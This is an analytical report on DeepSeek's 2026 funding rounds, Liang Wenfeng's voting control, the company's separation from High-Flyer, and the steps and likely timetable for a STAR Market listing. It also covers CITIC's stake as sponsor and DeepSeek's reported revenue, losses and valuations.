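The 19 others include China Telecom, the delivery company Meituan, the phone maker vivo and the appliance maker Midea, with about 3 billion yuan each. State investors supplied 2% of the first round and 27% of the second, according to The Information's figures, relayed in 财闻's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The same article lists the memory chip maker CXMT as an investor, but CXMT is not named among the 31 partners. It may have invested through a fund, as STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek required some industrial companies to do.

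### Whether the second round repeats the first round's terms

The second round repeats the main structure. Liang's company, Hangzhou Chengce, is also the general partner of the new partnership, so it again casts the votes. Liang gave up his direct place in the partnership in November, but this did not affect his control. 郑 reported that the new investors have no votes, and the public register supports this by listing Hangzhou Chengce as the general partner.

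Less is known about the other terms. A person close to the deal told STAR Market Daily that first-round investors got allocations first, so DeepSeek appears to have honoured their priority right. Investors who asked for better conditions were told they could not negotiate, and they received relatively little information about the company. No report says whether the five-year lock-up also applies to them.

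The national AI fund may again have been allowed to invest directly, as an exception. DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum on which ownership percentages are based, rose by about 3.471 million yuan to 19.919 million. The new partnership's 17.265% stake accounts for 3.439 million of the rise. The remaining 32,000 yuan or so presumably went to an existing shareholder, because the registration record of 17 November lists only one new shareholder. At the price Tencent paid, that capital would have cost about 980 million yuan, the amount the fund invested in June. Adding this to the partnership's 104.5 billion yuan gives 105.5 billion, the reported total. The sums fit closely, but this is only an inference, because nobody has reported a second direct investment by the fund.

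An exception would make practical sense. STAR Market Daily heard of one state investor that stayed out of the second round because it could not accept a place in the partnership structure.

If no other holdings changed, Liang now controls about 99.6% of DeepSeek's votes: 25.6% directly, 56.7% through the two older partnerships and 17.3% through the new one. The outside investors' economic interest is much larger than their voting power. Their first-round investment represents about 7% of the company after dilution by the second round, and their second-round investment represents more than 17%.

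### Converting the company and auditing its accounts

To convert into a joint-stock company under China's Company Law, DeepSeek needs two-thirds of the votes, and its new share capital cannot exceed its net assets. Liang can pass the resolution alone, and the two funding rounds have given DeepSeek ample assets. Past losses need not be an obstacle, because STAR Market review guidance lets a loss-making company convert without restarting its three-year record. In late November, the register showed no sign of a conversion.

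To list, DeepSeek needs clean audit opinions on three years of accounts and an accounting firm's unqualified report on its internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and unauthorised spending. StoneX's *DeepSeek IPO* (2026), a broker's guide for investors, mentions reports in July of discussions with accounting firms, but DeepSeek has not named an auditor. The earliest years could be the hardest to audit, because the accounts must include the true cost of whatever High-Flyer supplied.

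DeepSeek must also identify its owners. CSRC guidance requires applicants to disclose and unwind any nominee holdings, where one person secretly holds shares for another. If an entity exists only to hold the applicant's shares, the applicant must count the people behind it as shareholders. If the total exceeds 200, excluding members of a qualifying staff plan, the company may have made an unauthorised public offering. A regulated private fund generally counts as one shareholder.

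The rush to invest has made this harder. STAR Market Daily found 13 listed companies, including the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue, behind a single Monolith fund. According to StoneX, the Financial Times found special-purpose vehicles charging upfront fees of more than 15% for indirect exposure to DeepSeek. If people behind such vehicles have undisclosed claims on DeepSeek shares, the sponsor would have to find them and get the claims resolved before filing.

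DeepSeek seems to have anticipated the problem. It rejected at least one would-be investor after seeing that investor's name on a fund's list, STAR Market Daily reported. The Financial Times reported that Liang was personally screening investors, partly to reduce governance complications before an IPO.

### Separating DeepSeek from High-Flyer

The CSRC's registration measures require an issuer to have complete assets of its own and to be independent in staff, finances and organisation. Its controller's other businesses must not compete with it in a way that seriously harms it. Its related-party transactions, meaning deals with its controller, managers or their companies, must not seriously compromise its independence or be obviously unfair. The measures permit ordinary deals with these parties at a fair price, provided the issuer discloses them.

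Competition is probably the smallest concern, since High-Flyer manages investments and DeepSeek develops models. Shared staff could matter more. The prospectus rules require an issuer to explain whether its general manager, finance chief and other senior managers hold executive posts or draw pay at the controller's other companies, and whether its finance staff work for those companies. An issuer normally counts as independent only if there is no such overlap. Liang could remain a director of a High-Flyer company while managing DeepSeek, but he would have to give up any executive role at High-Flyer. Researchers who moved between High-Flyer and DeepSeek would also need clear employment contracts and, most importantly, documents assigning their inventions to DeepSeek.

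A prospectus would have to explain who owned the **computers** DeepSeek used and what DeepSeek paid to use them. The often-quoted figure of $5.576 million for training V3 doesn't show this, because it was calculated by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, according to 智研咨询. If High-Flyer lent DeepSeek the chips cheaply, DeepSeek's past costs would look too low, and reviewers could ask whether it would have managed without the help. A simple solution is for DeepSeek to use the new money to buy the equipment it needs or rent it at market prices.

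Any loans from High-Flyer would need to be put on proper terms or repaid. Reviewers are stricter about money going from an issuer to its controller, because the controller is then using other shareholders' cash. DeepSeek has raised a reported 156.5 billion yuan in two rounds and is now the richer of the two. Placing some of that cash in High-Flyer's funds, for example, would create a new related-party transaction shortly before an application, though there is no report that DeepSeek has done this.

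Trade with the new shareholders is less of a problem. Some internet companies that invested plan to do business with DeepSeek, according to STAR Market Daily. But a shareholder normally becomes a related party only at 5%, and Tencent's combined stake comes to about 4%. DeepSeek would still have to disclose Tencent if it were a major customer or supplier.

DeepSeek has published nothing about its separation from High-Flyer. The evidence will appear in the related-party section of the prospectus, which must cover the whole reporting period. This is probably the part of the preparation most likely to cause trouble, because reorganising DeepSeek's present arrangements won't change what happened in 2024.

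### Directors and a finance chief

At least a third of a listed company's directors must be independent, including one accounting professional. Independent directors cannot work for the company or for its controller's other businesses. A board audit committee with a majority of independent directors oversees the accounts. By late November, the press had not named any independent directors of DeepSeek. Finding them should not delay a listing for long, and the company register will list them once DeepSeek appoints them.

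The independent directors would have limited independence, because shareholders elect them and Liang controls nearly all the votes. They matter most for transactions with High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. Above a certain size, these transactions need approval from a majority of the independent directors before they reach the full board. The largest go to a shareholders' meeting, where interested shareholders may not vote. Liang could therefore lose a vote on a deal with High-Flyer despite controlling DeepSeek.

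On 15 September Reuters reported, citing two people with knowledge of the matter, that DeepSeek planned to make Yan Wentao its first chief financial officer. Yan, born in 1991, was a partner at GL Ventures, the venture capital arm of Hillhouse Investment. 刘 reported that Yan took the job in late September.

Yan suits a company dealing with dozens of investors, but his reported experience is in making deals, and someone will also have to build the accounting systems that auditors test. One of his best-known investments was MiniMax, a direct rival of DeepSeek. If he kept a financial interest in it, DeepSeek would need to deal with the conflict and probably disclose it. Hillhouse is not a DeepSeek shareholder, which removes one possible complication.

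Yan's arrival is unlikely to break the rule against major adverse changes in management in the two years before listing, because he filled an empty post and reviewers would struggle to call that adverse. He does not, however, qualify for the guidance's most lenient treatment, which is for managers promoted from within or appointed by existing shareholders.

### Unequal voting rights

STAR Market companies may give their founders special shares with extra votes. A company must create these shares before it lists, with the approval of two-thirds of the votes. Each special share can carry at most ten times the votes of an ordinary share. The holder must be a director who has contributed greatly to the company, or an entity that such a director controls, and holders together must own at least 10% of the voting shares. Ordinary shares must keep at least 10% of the total votes. Every share has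 one vote on some matters, including changes to the articles of association, mergers and the appointment of independent directors and auditors.

Unitree is a recent precedent. After its IPO, its founder, Wang Xingxing, directly owned only 21.4% of the company but controlled 65.3% of the votes through special shares and a staff partnership, according to Huxiu's *梁文锋，为什么投王兴兴？* (2026).

Liang has less need for such shares. If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10% of the enlarged company, as Unitree did, he would still control about 90% of the votes. Even if every outside investor in the two private rounds later moved its shares out of his partnerships, he would control about 68%, just above the two-thirds needed to pass the most important resolutions. Staff shares and later fundraising would reduce that figure.

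Special shares would protect Liang against such dilution, but he could introduce them only before the IPO. The prospectus would need to justify the arrangement, and public investors might pay less for shares with less voting power. Giving all his shares ten votes each would break the rules, because other shareholders would then hold less than a tenth of the votes. There are no reports that DeepSeek plans to use special shares.

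### When existing investors could sell

Three legal lock-ups could apply to DeepSeek's existing shares, on top of the one in the first-round contracts:

- The Company Law bars every shareholder from selling pre-IPO shares for one year after listing.
- Under CSRC guidance from 2021, anyone who became a shareholder in the 12 months before the application may not sell those shares for 36 months after acquiring them.
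- STAR Market rules bar a controller from selling for 36 months after listing. If the company is still making losses, the ban lasts for three full financial years, followed by two years in which the controller may sell no more than 2% of the company annually.

The rule on recent investors would apply to both rounds on the reported timetable. First-round investors had invested by mid-June 2026, and the second-round partnership joined the register on 17 November. An application in early 2027 would fall within 12 months of both dates, so the bans would run until about June and November 2029. DeepSeek could avoid them only by applying after November 2027.

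The controller's lock-up may last longer. It covers shares Liang holds indirectly, and outside investors hold their stakes through partnerships he runs, so on a strict reading it locks up their shares too. If DeepSeek lists in the second quarter of 2027, the normal lock-up would end in the second quarter of 2030. If it is still unprofitable, a stricter version would last until the end of 2030. The stricter version may well apply, since StoneX relays reports that DeepSeek was losing money in 2026.

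The first-round contracts probably outlast the legal lock-ups. If their five-year period began in June 2026, it would end in June 2031, but the reports do not give a start date. The legal lock-ups would therefore make little difference to first-round investors. Their effect on second-round investors would depend on terms that have not been published.

Some of the investors' other rights would have to end with the listing. Listed companies must give all shareholders price-sensitive information at the same time, so they can't give a few investors preferential access to financial information. A priority right to buy into later rounds would also conflict with selling shares to the public. DeepSeek's advisers would normally end such rights before filing.

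### Frontier research as a listed company

According to accounts of private meetings, DeepSeek has promised to put frontier research before short-term products, but the company has not published this as a commitment. StoneX describes the goal as progress towards artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

Chinese company law does not forbid a listed company from working this way. Directors owe the company duties of loyalty and care, but these do not require them to maximise the next quarter's profit. The STAR Market's financial delisting test covers companies that make a loss and have annual revenue below 100 million yuan. It does not apply to companies listed under the fifth standard for their first several years. DeepSeek's reported revenue is well above that threshold.

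Listing would make Liang's research promise more specific. The prospectus has to state what the IPO money is for, and changing that use later requires a shareholder vote. If Liang put his promise in the prospectus as a public undertaking, the Securities Law could make him liable to investors who lost money because he broke it. Once listed, DeepSeek would have to report its results every quarter, explain any losses and disclose important events promptly. The lab is used to publishing its work when it is ready, but a major model release could move the share price, so researchers would have to keep the timing confidential and avoid trading on it.

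The best argument that a listing will change DeepSeek comes from Liang, who once kept investors out because he expected them to demand quick commercialisation. A listing would bring in far more of them. They would have influence even without votes, because DeepSeek will need more money for computing and a low share price would make it expensive to raise. Researchers who own shares would also start to care about the price. Guideline No. 10 already requires applicants using the fifth standard to have a definite commercial plan. DeepSeek may have begun to change, though its September recruitment drive is weak evidence of a retreat from research. The drive, for about 150 engineers, included no AI research posts, as 金融界 noted, but Cui Tianyi, who leads one of DeepSeek's engineering teams, attributed the hiring to rapid growth in training and evaluation work as well as in users and requests.

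The counterargument is based on how little power the investors have. They have accepted minority stakes without votes, and at least the first group agreed not to sell for five years. Public shareholders could not replace the board or force a change of strategy while Liang controls around 90% of the votes. They also could not normally demand their money back, so an IPO would give DeepSeek permanent capital for projects that take years to pay off. Liang has also put 20 billion yuan of his own money into the company, and for years he chose research over raising money to build products.

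He appears to have enough control to withstand shareholder pressure until at least 2030. But he could still choose to favour products over research if research became too expensive or too many researchers left. The planned use of the IPO money will be the first detailed public evidence of his choice, particularly the split between training new models and serving customers.

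## From hiring a sponsor to the first day of trading

The listing procedure starts with due diligence and tutoring. About halfway through, the applicant publishes its prospectus, which would show how Liang plans to spend the IPO money. The exchange's questions, a committee vote, CSRC registration and pricing follow. Every stage except due diligence leaves a public record, so outsiders can follow an applicant's progress fairly closely.

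| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed or usual | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | Sponsor, lawyers, auditors | No limit; usually months | None |
| Tutoring filing | Sponsor files with the CSRC's local office | Five working days after signing the agreement | Entry on the CSRC's website |
| Tutoring | Sponsor and the company's managers | Normally at least three months | Progress reports |
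| Tutoring acceptance | CSRC's local office | About 20 working days | Change of status on the CSRC's website |
| Application | Sponsor files; exchange accepts or refuses the documents | Five working days | Draft prospectus on the exchange's website |
| Questions | Exchange | First letter within 20 working days | Question letters and replies |
| Listing committee | Committee run by the exchange | One meeting, sometimes two | Meeting notice and result |
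| Registration | CSRC | 20 working days | Registration decision |
| Pricing and first trade | Company, sponsor, investors | Within a year of registration; often about a month | Price and listing announcements |

Once the exchange accepts an application, it and the CSRC together have three months to reach a decision. This excludes the time the company takes to answer questions, which is limited to three months in total. A decision can therefore take six months, or longer if the exchange suspends the review.

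### Due diligence and tutoring

During due diligence, the sponsor collects the evidence it will later use to vouch for the company. CITIC Securities' *发行保荐书* (2025), its sponsor's letter for the chip designer Moore Threads, describes this work. A team of 14, led by two named representatives, checked the company's registration history, main contracts, ownership of assets and compliance certificates, and interviewed its controller, managers and core technical staff. In the letter, CITIC accepts that it must compensate investors who lose money because its documents are false or misleading. A sponsor that finds something it cannot vouch for may withdraw at this stage without having to disclose this publicly.

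Tutoring is the first public step. The sponsor signs an agreement with the company and files it with the CSRC office where the company is registered, which for DeepSeek is the Zhejiang office. The sponsor then teaches the directors, senior managers, controller and large shareholders their legal duties, and gets the company to correct faults in its accounts or governance. At the end, the local office tests the managers and checks the sponsor's work, but does not judge whether the company deserves to list. The office's completion letter is valid for 12 months, and a company that applies later has to go through acceptance again.

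Companies with an ownership dispute or weak accounts to fix can stay in tutoring for years. Some give up, and others change sponsor. The AI chip designer Enflame began tutoring with the investment bank CICC in August 2024, but its sponsor was CITIC when it applied to list in January 2026. So DeepSeek's reported choice of CITIC may not be final, even if the two sign an agreement.

### Application and review

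Several internal votes come before an application. Moore Threads' board approved its plan on 15 May 2025, and its shareholders did so on 25 May. CITIC's review committee voted on 29 May to let the application go forward. The firm's rules require approval from two-thirds of the members present. The exchange accepted the documents on 30 June.

Acceptance means only that the documents are complete. The exchange then sends written questions through the sponsor and publishes the questions and replies. Enflame's *审核问询函之回复报告* (2026) answers a letter that the exchange sent on 11 February 2026, 20 days after accepting the application. The letter had 14 headings, including core technology, continuing losses, related-party transactions, the controller and the planned use of the money raised. The reply runs to more than 200 pages.

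The exchange asked about Enflame's dependence on Tencent, its main internet customer, and whether its chips were so closely adapted to Tencent's systems that the company would struggle to win other customers. It also asked Enflame to justify a large write-down in 2022 of unsold second-generation products.

Enflame agreed that its chips were highly adapted to Tencent but denied that they were useful only to Tencent. It wrote that one potential internet customer had placed a small order for testing and another was negotiating the terms of a volume order. It also said that its software already supported nearly 1,000 AI models, and that one person could move a moderately complex application from Nvidia's software in about a day. Enflame said it had made no large write-down in 2022, but had written down about 126 million yuan of inventory at the end of 2023, after ChatGPT shifted demand towards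 large language models that its older chips ran poorly.

CITIC then had to explain how it had checked these answers. Its staff had interviewed managers, visited Tencent and inspected records of the chips deployed there. A DeepSeek application would probably face similar questions about its dealings with High-Flyer, its losses and its supply of computing power. 字母AI (2026), in *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, expected regulators also to ask how investors' stakes in Liang's partnerships would convert into listed shares, and when investors could sell.

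The reply also shows how much an applicant can withhold. Enflame identified its prospective customers only as "A" and "B". In a table comparing chips, it gave detailed specifications for Nvidia's and AMD's products but described its own only as being at a leading domestic level.

Many unsuccessful applications end in withdrawal, often after questions the company cannot answer well. The exchange can also suspend a review, for instance because the accounts have expired. Accounts are valid for six months after the period they cover, and a company can obtain an extension of up to three months. Inspectors may visit the company, and withdrawing the application does not necessarily stop an inspection.

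If the application reaches the listing committee, its members vote on whether the company meets the conditions. The committee can postpone its decision once, for up to two months. A company that the committee or the CSRC turns down must wait six months before applying again.

Losses and American sanctions don't necessarily prevent a listing. Moore Threads listed even though it lost about 1.6 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 438 million, and had been on the US Entity List, which restricts its access to American technology, since October 2023. CITIC described both as risks in its letter.

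### Registration, pricing and the first trade

After a favourable vote, the exchange sends the file to the CSRC, which can register the IPO, refuse it or return it with more questions. Registration is valid for a year, so the company has some choice over when to sell. The sponsor invites fund managers, insurers and other institutions to bid, and uses the bids to set a price with the company. Individuals then apply for shares at that price, and a lottery usually decides who gets them.

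According to CITIC's letter, an offering can still fail at this point if too few institutions make valid bids or subscribe, or if the company's total market value at the offer price falls below the minimum in its chosen listing standard. The second is unlikely for DeepSeek, because its private valuation is far above the minimum in every standard.

Regulators can also stop a listing after registration, until trading begins. The CSRC registered the STAR Market IPO of the payments company Ant Group in October 2020. On 3 November, two days before trading was due to begin, the exchange suspended the listing, citing changes in financial regulation and a meeting between regulators and Ant's controller, Jack Ma. Ant, which is based in Hangzhou, like DeepSeek, has never listed.

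### Confidential pre-review

In June 2025 the CSRC opened a pilot scheme that lets some technology companies go through much of the exchange's questioning in private. It is for companies, including those working on key technologies, that could suffer serious harm from disclosing their technology or listing plans too early. The company submits much the same documents as in a formal application. The exchange reviews them and asks questions without publishing anything, even the fact that the company has applied.

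Pre-review shortens the period of public scrutiny and lets a company drop its plan quietly if the questions go badly. The company must still file a formal application, which can fail. When the exchange accepts that application, the company has to publish the earlier questions and answers along with its prospectus.

The memory chip maker CXMT was the first company to list through pre-review, according to Deloitte China, which worked on the offering. DeepSeek's prospectus could reveal how it obtains advanced chips, which would interest competitors and US officials. Pre-review would appeal to DeepSeek because it would delay that disclosure until the company was nearly ready to list. It would do less to keep the listing plan itself secret, since newspapers have covered it since July 2026.

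A company that uses confidential pre-review still has to go through tutoring, and the tutoring filing is public. CXMT's filing appeared in July 2025, months before its prospectus became public. The lack of a known tutoring filing for DeepSeek is therefore informative even if the company intends to use pre-review.

### How long recent applicants took

Moore Threads took the ordinary route and CXMT the confidential one. Their public records allow a rough comparison.

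| Step | Moore Threads | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring filing | November 2024 | July 2025 |
| Exchange accepts application | 30 June 2025 | 30 December 2025 |
| Listing committee approves | 26 September 2025 | By 27 May 2026 |
| CSRC registers the IPO | 30 October 2025 | Between late May and mid-July 2026 |
| First trade | 5 December 2025 | 27 July 2026 |
| Acceptance to first trade | 158 days | 209 days |
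| Tutoring filing to first trade | Nearly 13 months | Nearly 13 months |

The committee date for CXMT is an inference from the publication of the registration version of its prospectus, which Deloitte China dates to 27 May. Applicants produce this version after the committee approves them. CXMT sold 6.688 billion shares and raised more than 57.9 billion yuan, which fits the price of 8.66 yuan a share that TechNode reported in mid-July.

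CXMT's public review was no shorter than Moore Threads', even though CXMT had gone through pre-review. This is only one case, and CXMT's offering was about seven times as large, but it suggests that DeepSeek should not count on the confidential route to save time.

Enflame was slower to reach the application stage, taking about 17 months from its first tutoring filing in August 2024 to the exchange's acceptance of its application on 22 January 2026. The exchange then sent its first question letter within three weeks, inside the limit of 20 working days. Much of the difference in timing between companies therefore seems to arise during tutoring, for which the rules set a minimum length but no maximum.

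Moore Threads converted into a joint-stock company on 28 October 2024 and filed for tutoring about two weeks later. Companies commonly take these steps in that order, so DeepSeek's conversion would be a good sign that a tutoring filing was near.

### DeepSeek's stage and its target dates

Based on public evidence, DeepSeek is still at the first stage. According to a report that 金融界 relayed on 9 September, CITIC was doing due diligence and the two companies had not signed a tutoring agreement. By late November, there was still no public sign of a tutoring filing or of DeepSeek's conversion into a joint-stock company.

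The reported target dates were more ambitious:

- **July:** Bloomberg's sources expected an application as soon as 2026 and a listing in 2027, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek may file mainland IPO application this year* (2026).
- **September:** Reuters had DeepSeek only beginning the process in 2026, while 腾讯科技 suggested an application by the end of the year.
- **October:** The Wall Street Journal described preparations for a possible listing early in 2027, according to TechNode.
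- **November:** 刘 described market talk of a prospectus at the end of 2026 and a listing at some point in 2027.

An application in 2026 no longer looks feasible. With a three-month minimum for tutoring, DeepSeek would have needed to file for it by about the end of September to apply by 31 December. The minimum applies "in principle", which leaves the local office some discretion. The chipmaker SMIC spent less than a month in tutoring in May 2020, before the present rules, but it was already listed in Hong Kong and had years of published accounts. DeepSeek would first have to convert into a joint-stock company, and it could not apply until it had finished tutoring.

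DeepSeek could still begin the IPO process in 2026, as Reuters reported it intended to, by signing a tutoring agreement in December. If the filing were in place on Monday 7 December, three months would end on Sunday 7 March 2027. DeepSeek could then apply on 8 March at the earliest, assuming the local office completed its acceptance work immediately. If that work took 20 working days, the application would move to about 6 April.

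The first day of trading then depends on how long the review takes. The dates in the table are based on the pace of earlier applicants, with filing and acceptance treated as happening on the same day.

| Assumption | Application | First trade |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum tutoring, immediate acceptance, SMIC's 45-day review and sale | 8 March 2027 | 22 April 2027 |
| Minimum tutoring, 20 days for acceptance, Moore Threads' 158 days | 6 April 2027 | 11 September 2027 |
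| Minimum tutoring, 20 days for acceptance, CXMT's 209 days | 6 April 2027 | 1 November 2027 |
| Moore Threads' pace throughout, from tutoring filing to first trade | Late July 2027 | End of December 2027 |

The October report of a listing "early next year" therefore looks unrealistic, unless regulators waive the usual minimum. Fortune's earliest date, the second quarter of 2027, is possible but would require a pace close to SMIC's, which was exceptional. A first trade between September and December 2027 is more plausible, and each month without a tutoring filing pushes that range back by a month.

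Political support could shorten the exchange's work but would do less to shorten DeepSeek's, because the auditors have to finish the 2026 accounts and CITIC has to trace dozens of investors and the company's past dealings with High-Flyer. DeepSeek reportedly planned to complete financial statements by the end of December, which is too early to include audited results for all of 2026. Accounts that stopped at September 2026 would expire at the end of March without an extension, so an application in March or April would almost certainly need the full-year figures.

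### CITIC's stake in DeepSeek

CITIC is expected to judge whether DeepSeek is fit to list, and it also owns about 1.3% of the company through Hangzhou Chengyan, the second-round partnership. 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026) lists the stake's registered owner as CITIC Securities Investment (中信证券投资有限公司), the subsidiary that invests the brokerage's own money. The stake cost an estimated 8 billion yuan.

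Chinese rules allow a sponsor to own shares in its client. The sponsor must review the conflict of interest, get an opinion from its compliance staff and disclose the holding. If the sponsor and its important affiliates together own more than 7% of the client, CSRC guidance requires a second, unconnected sponsor to take the lead.

That limit applies to the CITIC subsidiary's 1.3% interest in DeepSeek, not its 7.65% share of the partnership. Another investor in the partnership, the private equity firm CPE, grew out of a fund manager in which CITIC Securities held a large stake. Even if reviewers also counted CPE's interest of about 0.6%, the total would be less than 2%, so the size of the holding would not prevent CITIC from acting as sole sponsor.

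The Securities Association of China, the industry's self-regulatory body, restricts when brokers can invest their own money in companies they tutor or sponsor. The subsidiary that makes such investments may not invest in a company once the broker has signed an agreement to tutor or sponsor it, or has begun that work in substance, whichever comes first. The rule exempts shares that a sponsor must buy in the IPO. It is meant to stop a broker from using its position as sponsor to obtain cheap shares, or from approving a weak company because it has just invested in it.

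CITIC's position is unclear from the public dates. Fundraising began in mid-July 2026, and Liang's side set up the partnership in August. Caijing's sources expected investors to sign in late August. CITIC was reported to be doing due diligence by 9 September, but the round was not reported complete until 22 October. CITIC's subsidiary appeared in the register only in November. Before that change, according to 智东西, the partnership had registered contributions of only 6,000 yuan, so the register does not show when each investor committed.

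If CITIC Securities Investment signed a binding agreement in August and the sponsor's team started work in September, the investment came first and the rule is not an obstacle. If the subsidiary committed in October, after the sponsor's team had started, CITIC would appear to have broken the rule. It might argue that the September due diligence was for the investment, since investors also examine a company before buying in, or that early contact did not amount to sponsor work in substance. The anonymous report linked the due diligence to the IPO, which makes the first argument less convincing, but a one-line account from an unnamed source is weak evidence of a breach.

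The Moore Threads case offers only limited reassurance. In its letter for that company, CITIC disclosed that it and its affiliates indirectly held a combined stake of less than 0.1%, and explained that other investment entities had made those investment decisions independently. CITIC's DeepSeek stake is more than 13 times as large in percentage terms, and its own subsidiary chose to invest. Reviewers would have good reason to ask when the investment was decided, agreed and paid for, and when the sponsor's team started.

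CITIC also has a financial reason to want the IPO to succeed at a high price. A 10% rise in DeepSeek's value would add about 800 million yuan to an 8 billion yuan stake. STAR Market rules give CITIC a smaller reason to want a low price, because a sponsor's subsidiary must buy some of the shares on offer and hold them for two years. In an offering of 5 billion yuan or more, the subsidiary buys 2%, up to 1 billion yuan. That is at most about an eighth of what CITIC has already invested. The sponsor's liability for a false prospectus is a stronger restraint.

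CITIC would have difficulty selling the stake quickly in any case. 腾讯科技 reported in September that new second-round investors were expected to face a three-year lock-up, shorter than the five years agreed in the first round. That would at least give CITIC a financial interest in DeepSeek's performance well beyond the first day of trading.

If the timing proved to be a problem, DeepSeek could appoint a different sponsor. It had been in contact with several leading brokerages, according to 腾讯科技. CICC would be an obvious alternative, but IT之家 lists entities linked to CICC among the second-round investors, so it could have the same problem. A brokerage that had not invested in that round should avoid the problem, but it would have to repeat some of the due diligence.

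The tutoring filing will name the sponsor DeepSeek has chosen. CITIC would explain its stake later, in the sponsor's letter that accompanies the prospectus. The exchange's questions should show whether reviewers accept the explanation.

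## DeepSeek's revenue and the value put on it

DeepSeek and its sponsor will have to agree on a share price, which investors will compare with what the company earns. DeepSeek has never published accounts. Anhui Korrun, the luggage maker with an indirect stake, left DeepSeek's assets, revenue and profit out of its July filing because they were trade secrets, according to 证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026). The available figures therefore come from people who spoke to journalists anonymously.

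### Revenue and losses

The most detailed figures all come from one report, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025*, published on 26 August 2026. It cited two people with knowledge of the company's finances, who put revenue for January to July at about 475 million yuan ($70.7 million). That was roughly ten times the total for 2025, which implies 2025 revenue of about 48 million yuan. According to The Standard's *DeepSeek's first seven month revenue surged tenfold to 475 million yuan*, the report also gave a net loss of around 715 million yuan for the seven months and 935 million for 2025.

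Caijing's 4 September article drew on several people involved in the fundraising, but it took the 475 million figure from recent media reports, as 凤凰网's *消息称DeepSeek前7个月营收约4.75亿元，算力花了110亿元* (2026) shows. The article therefore doesn't independently support the figure, which DeepSeek has not confirmed.

Annualised revenue, or the "run rate", looks far higher. The Information put it at $400 million to $500 million in mid-July. By 24 September it had reached $1 billion, according to the outlet's article *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising*. Liang gave investors the September figure while seeking funding from them.

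The July run rate is hard to reconcile with the revenue for the seven months. A rate of $400 million a year is about $33 million a month. If DeepSeek had earned that in both June and July, only about $4 million of the $70.7 million would remain for January to May, or less than $1 million a month. Yet Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that DeepSeek was already earning $12 million a year, or $1 million a month, at the end of 2025. The July figure was probably based on a short, busy period. It might also have included credit that customers had bought but not yet used, which accountants do not count as revenue.

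Even so, DeepSeek's revenue should be much higher in 2026 than in 2025. If it earned at an annualized rate of $500 million in August and $1 billion from September to December, its revenue for the year would be about $445 million, or 3 billion yuan. That estimate is probably high, given the problem with July's run rate.

DeepSeek's reported revenue of 48 million yuan in 2025 is too low for the revenue tests in the second and fourth listing standards, but its reported revenue for the first seven months of 2026 would pass both. DeepSeek could therefore use those standards only with audited accounts for 2026.

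DeepSeek reportedly spent about 11 billion yuan on computing infrastructure from January to July, 15 times its net loss for the period. The loss can be so much smaller than the spending because a company that buys chips spreads their cost over several years of accounts. If 8 billion yuan went on equipment with a five-year life, for instance, it would add 1.6 billion a year to DeepSeek's costs, so losses could grow even while revenue rises.

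By comparison, Z.ai, known in Chinese as Zhipu, lost 4.72 billion yuan in 2025 on revenue of 724 million, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). DeepSeek's reported loss was a fifth as large. It may have run its research more cheaply, but any free or cheap computing from High-Flyer would also have reduced the loss.

### What customers pay for

Nearly all of DeepSeek's revenue comes from its API, through which developers use its models and pay by the token. Its chatbot is free and carries no advertising, according to 张 in *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*. None of the reports mentions significant income from subscriptions or licences.

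DeepSeek's API had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, compared with 44.6% for the whole company, according to 张, in *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which exclude research. If the API brought in all 475 million yuan of revenue, it earned a gross profit of about 394 million, while the company as a whole earned only 212 million. The difference of around 180 million would then be the cost of running something that brought in almost no revenue, probably the free chatbot.

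DeepSeek became popular through low prices but began raising them sharply in 2026. On 17 August it introduced separate peak and off-peak prices. For V4-Flash, its smaller main model, the price of a million tokens of output rose from 2 yuan to 9 yuan at peak times and 4.5 yuan off-peak. The price of new input rose from 1 yuan to 3 yuan at peak times and 1.5 yuan off-peak. These prices are calculated from the new rates and percentage increases in 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026).

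A customer who sends a billion tokens of new input in a month and receives 200 million tokens of output used to pay 1,400 yuan. The same customer now pays 2,400 yuan if all the work happens off-peak, or 4,800 yuan if it all happens at peak times, so DeepSeek earns 1.7 to 3.4 times as much from the same use.

The price rise casts some doubt on how much of the recent growth came from demand. Sacra estimates that the run rate doubled from $500 million in August to $1 billion in September, and based on the example above, the price rise could account for most or all of that. Paid usage may even have fallen. Liang told investors that the higher prices had not driven customers away, which could still be true if those customers moved work to cheaper hours or sent fewer tokens.

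DeepSeek still has room to charge more, judging by its rivals' prices. The larger V4-Pro now costs $3.96 per million output tokens at peak times, up from $0.87. Moonshot charges $15 for Kimi K3, and Anthropic charges $25 for Claude Opus 5.

The freely downloadable weights limit DeepSeek's prices more than its rivals' prices do. If DeepSeek charges well above the cost of running a model, its customers can get the same model from another cloud company. DeepSeek keeps customers by running its models more efficiently than others can, or by offering a better service. Liang also told investors that DeepSeek's smaller models ran smoothly on gaming chips in internal tests and could handle most everyday tasks. That would make them cheaper for DeepSeek to serve, but would also help customers run them on their own machines.

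Free downloads attract developers, some of whom become paying customers. The chatbot is a larger untapped source of income. MiniMax earned $42.6 million from its AI products in the first half of 2026, more than a third of its revenue, according to figures from TechNode. DeepSeek could introduce subscriptions or advertising, but Liang told investors that increasing revenue was not a priority.

### The valuations in order

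DeepSeek's reported valuation rose by about three-quarters between June and November 2026. Much of the increase was simply the new investors' cash.

| Date | Event | Pre-money (billion yuan) | Post-money (billion yuan) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | First round completed | About 320, or 300 if Liang's money counts as new | About 351 | Listed companies' filings and company register |
| Mid-July | Second round under discussion | At least 480 | Undecided | Anonymous sources |
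| August–September | 50 billion yuan sought | 500 | 550 | Anonymous sources |
| November | Second round registered | About 510 | 615.5 | Press reports |
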